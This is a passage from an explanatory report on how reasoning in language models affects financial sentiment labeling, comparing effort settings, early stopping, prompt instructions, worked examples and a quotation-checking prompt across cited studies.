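GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got their best scores on the PhraseBank when prompted to label directly, but the direct prompt didn't stop o3-mini from reasoning. To limit reasoning in a reasoning model, the user has to change a setting, and in several recent models reasoning can only be reduced, not turned off.

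Claude Sonnet 5 uses adaptive thinking by default, which means the model chooses whether and how long to reason for each request. Anthropic has removed the older manual mode, according to its *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for people who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, suggests that those who turned reasoning off on Claude Sonnet 4.6 consider a lower effort level on Sonnet 5 instead.

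Anthropic advises users who want Claude to reason less often to lower the effort level first and add instructions to the prompt only if that isn't enough. It describes the choice of level as a trade-off between quality and speed. Anthropic says Claude will almost always reason at "high", the default on several Claude models, so a user who never changes the setting will get reasoning even on plain sentences.

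Anthropic warns that changing the effort level between requests invalidates the prompt cache, the saved processing of text that the requests share. OpenAI lets developers change the effort level of its GPT-6 models during a conversation without losing the cache, and suggests less effort for routine follow-ups. Someone labeling thousands of separate sentences can avoid the problem by setting the level once.

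Cutting a model's reasoning short can make it add more inferences to the text. Kou and colleagues limited Qwen3-8B's reasoning to various token budgets and compared its answers with those it gave without reasoning. A budget of 128 tokens raised its rate of reading "some" as "not all" by 37.2 points, and a budget of 512 raised it by 5.1. The rate fell only at 1,024 tokens, by 21.8 points.

Changing the effort level can have equally uneven effects. For the newer Qwen3.8-27B, low effort lowered the same rate by 23.1 points, while medium effort left it unchanged, although the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. gpt-oss-20b also invented facts about nonexistent things more often at low effort than at medium. Lower effort usually saves time and money, but its effect on added assumptions needs to be measured for each model and task.

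Some models learn in training when to skip reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues compared DualMind-VLM, an image model trained to make this choice, with VL-Rethinker, which was trained to reason more. DualMind-VLM wrote 11.2 steps, less than half of VL-Rethinker's 23.4, and was about as accurate (66.3% against 66.6%). Its rate of harmful overthinking was also lower, at 8.6% against 11.1%. The researchers emphasise that the harm remained, but a reduction of more than a fifth would be worthwhile if it came from choosing when to reason. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

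Such a model also has to recognise which sentences are simple. o3-mini wrote far more about the property sentence than about the sentence reporting a smaller quarterly loss, even though only the second requires the reader to interpret a change. A model that judged difficulty the same way would do its longest reasoning on a simple sentence.

### Stopping when the answer settles

Early stopping lets the model begin reasoning normally, then cuts it short. Caldarella and colleagues asked their image models for an answer after every step and ended the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for K steps in a row.

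| Stopping rule | Accuracy (%) | Average steps | Harmful overthinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| K = 5 | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| K = 2 | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 |

The rule removed 48% of the steps with K = 5 and 70% with K = 2, but it made the models less accurate. It detects whether an answer is stable, which is different from whether it is right. Here are three invented traces on a neutral sentence, with N for "neutral" and P for "positive":

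| Answers after successive steps | Answer with K = 2 | Answer after the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| N, N, N, P, P, P | Neutral | Positive |
| N, P, P, P, P, P | Positive | Positive |
| P, P, P, N, N, N | Positive | Neutral |

The early-stopping rule prevents the error in the top trace. In the middle trace, the model abandons the right answer before the rule can take effect. In the bottom trace, the rule stops the model before it can correct itself. Caldarella and colleagues likewise suggest that aggressive stopping can cut off useful corrections.

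The reported rise in harmful overthinking is less certain than the fall in accuracy. Every answer in a shortened trace also appears in the full trace, so early stopping shouldn't raise the share of questions that the models answer correctly at some point. That share is the sum of final accuracy and the harmful overthinking rate. It was 66.5 + 10.1 = 76.6% without early stopping, but 82.7% with K = 5. The researchers may have generated new traces or calculated the rate differently. Even without those rates, the lower accuracy shows that stopping early lost more correct answers than it gained.

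The method also requires access to the trace, which rules out models whose providers hide it.

### Answering from an early point in the trace

Kou and colleagues tried a more selective method. When a question asked what the speaker of a sentence with "some" or "or" believed, they used the answer the model would give after the first 128 tokens of its trace. For all other questions, they used its answer after the full trace.

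The table compares this method with full reasoning and with a prompt instruction that described the task. In the "some"/"or" items, the model judges whether a sentence is an adequate description. On the literal questions, the strictly logical answer is correct. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Model | Method | "Some"/"or" items | Literal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Full reasoning | 1.2 | 87.9 |
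| Qwen3-8B | Instruction | 3.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer after 128 tokens | 20.5 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Full reasoning | 2.2 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Instruction | 2.6 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Answer after 128 tokens | 8.1 | 86.3 |

The early answer helped on the items it was designed for, but Qwen3-8B still got about four in five of them wrong. Accuracy on the literal questions stayed the same only because the method was not applied to them. The instruction raised the overall score by 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the early answer.

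Kou and colleagues call the method exploratory. They settled on it after two earlier rounds of experiments, and four remedies they had planned in advance failed in development. The two models also share a base model, so the result may not extend to other models.

The method would be hard to adapt to the property sentence. It recovers an inference that further reasoning removes, whereas o3-mini needed to drop one. GPT-4o had already described an expansion in the first sentence of its reasoning, so an answer taken after 128 tokens would have come too late to avoid the assumption. Choosing which sentences to treat this way would also be a problem. Software can find "some" by searching for it, but no single word identifies a plain description, and recognising one is most of what is needed to label it neutral.

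### Defining the task more precisely

The models in the financial experiment never received the annotators' rules, so better instructions could help even if reasoning did no harm. Careful instructions brought consistent gains, and *Does Explicit Reasoning Help in Finance?* concludes from them that precise task specification and cautious inference matter more in finance than explicit reasoning. This supports changing the prompt before changing the model, but the gains could come from any convention the instructions explained, not just from a rule against speculation.

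*Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) notes that results from prompted models are often sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to how researchers score the answers. The paper lists published PhraseBank scores of 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for the newer GPT-4o. Those scores come from different studies, so differences in set-up probably explain part of the gap.

The same paper describes a labelling method that tests more directly whether the text supports the label. The researcher writes each label as a statement, such as "The company received good news", and a model estimates how strongly the sentence being labelled entails it. The property sentence doesn't entail that statement, but a smaller quarterly loss doesn't strictly entail it either, so a very strict model would miss some real good news. The models used for this method also aren't specially adapted to financial language.

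Instructions can guide reasoning instead of replacing it. In *FinCoT*, Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025) added reasoning steps based on expert practice to prompts for questions in the style of financial analyst exams. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 80.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, and from 65.7% to 75.7% for Fin-R1, a model trained for finance. Other structured reasoning prompts produced outputs up to 8.9 times as long. For sentiment, the first step could be to check whether the sentence reports any event at all. The method takes experts' time, since exam questions and news sentences need different steps.

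### Worked examples

Vamvourellis and Mehta left examples out of their prompts because the choice of examples could affect the results and reveal information about the labels.

When Huang and Wang added examples to their prompts, the average gap between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on IMDB film reviews shrank from 5.9 F1 points to 1.3. Most of the improvement came from DeepSeek-R1, which caught up with DeepSeek-V3. For the other four pairs, the average gap shrank only from 2.4 to 1.6 points. The scores with examples are also biased upward, since each is the model's best result from seven settings between 0 and 50 examples.

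Each example gave a text and its label but left the explanation blank, so the models learned from the examples how to label but not how to reason.

Reasoning may help less once a prompt contains examples. On the Amazon reviews, turning reasoning on in the same model raised scores slightly when the prompt had no examples, but lowered them by an average of 3.0 points when each mode had the number of examples that worked best for it. Two of the seven models accounted for most of that loss. Adding examples raised the score of one of them, Qwen3-32B, from 75.7 to 89.0 with reasoning off and from 74.9 to 84.8 with it on.

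Examples also corrected most of the errors in the grade-prediction task that Gema and colleagues designed. When the prompts included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, all nine models predicted grades more accurately. For eight of them, extra reasoning no longer made much difference. Claude Opus 4 kept relying on hours of study at every reasoning budget. The researchers found that models looked for the most similar students among the examples. However, o3-mini's predictions still got worse as its imposed reasoning budget grew. Examples might therefore help less with the model that mislabelled the property sentence, although predicting a number is very different from labelling a sentence.

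Examples lengthen every prompt, and someone has to choose them well. To help with the property sentence, they would need to include plain company descriptions labelled neutral, ideally with verbs like "acquires". If every example describes an event, the model could learn to treat every sentence as news.

### Asking for the words that support the label

None of the four prompts in *Reasoning or Overthinking* defined "neutral" or asked the model to quote the words that support its label. The example prompt below does both but has not been tested.

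> The sentence below comes from a news story about a company. Decide whether it reports good or bad news for the company's share price.
>
> First, copy the exact words that report an event, a result or a change. If there are none, write "none".
>
> Then choose one label:
>
> - Positive: these words report something that is usually good for a share price.
> - Negative: these words report something that is usually bad for a share price.
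> - Neutral: the sentence reports no event, result or change, or only one that would not usually affect a share price.
> - Can't tell: the sentence reports something that could affect the share price, but does not give enough information to say in which direction.
>
> You may use general knowledge of business and do arithmetic with figures in the sentence. Do not assume events that the sentence does not report. A statement of what the company regularly does is not an event.
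>
> Sentence: (the sentence about Pacific Office Properties Trust)

The right response is "none", followed by "neutral". A model that invented an expansion would have to quote words that report one, and software could check whether those words appear in the sentence. GPT-4o and o3-mini both wrote "expanding its portfolio" in their explanations, and the software would reject that phrase because it isn't in the sentence.

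It would accept "acquires", however, because a quotation shows which words the model relied on but not whether it interpreted them correctly. The prompt therefore includes the rule about regular activities. That rule was written with o3-mini's mistake already known, so only a test on new sentences could show whether it helps more widely. Since the prompt changes several things at once, a test should also try the definitions and the request for a quotation separately.

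Asking a reasoning model for a supporting quotation may come too late, because the model could choose a label such as "positive" in its hidden reasoning and then look for a passage to justify it.

### When less reasoning would lose a sound inference

Reasoning led GPT-4o to take the airline's emptier planes into account, but only its direct answer matched the annotators' label. A user who wants to predict the annotators' labels would prefer the direct answer, while an analyst looking for signs of trouble would prefer the reasoned one.

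Models lose more accuracy without reasoning when the task requires more working out. When Caldarella and colleagues made the image model R1-VL answer immediately, its accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 79.6% on science diagrams, but from 52.8% to 26.2% on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams.

Turning reasoning off to prevent unsupported additions would also lose some inferences that the text supports. Kou and colleagues found that reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9.9 points on presuppositions taken from real text, and by 10.1 points on a group of tasks about what speakers mean in context. Examples in the prompt don't always make up for this loss. In Huang and Wang's test with 27 emotions, turning reasoning on in the same model still raised scores by 3.4 points on average when the prompts could include examples.

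A user labelling thousands of sentences won't know in advance which ones need reasoning. They can label each sentence twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on, and have a person read those where the labels differ. Comparing GPT-4o's direct and long-reasoning answers this way would have flagged both the property sentence and the airline sentence. However, this method doubles the number of requests, misses errors the model makes both ways, and can't be used with a model like o3-mini, which always reasons.
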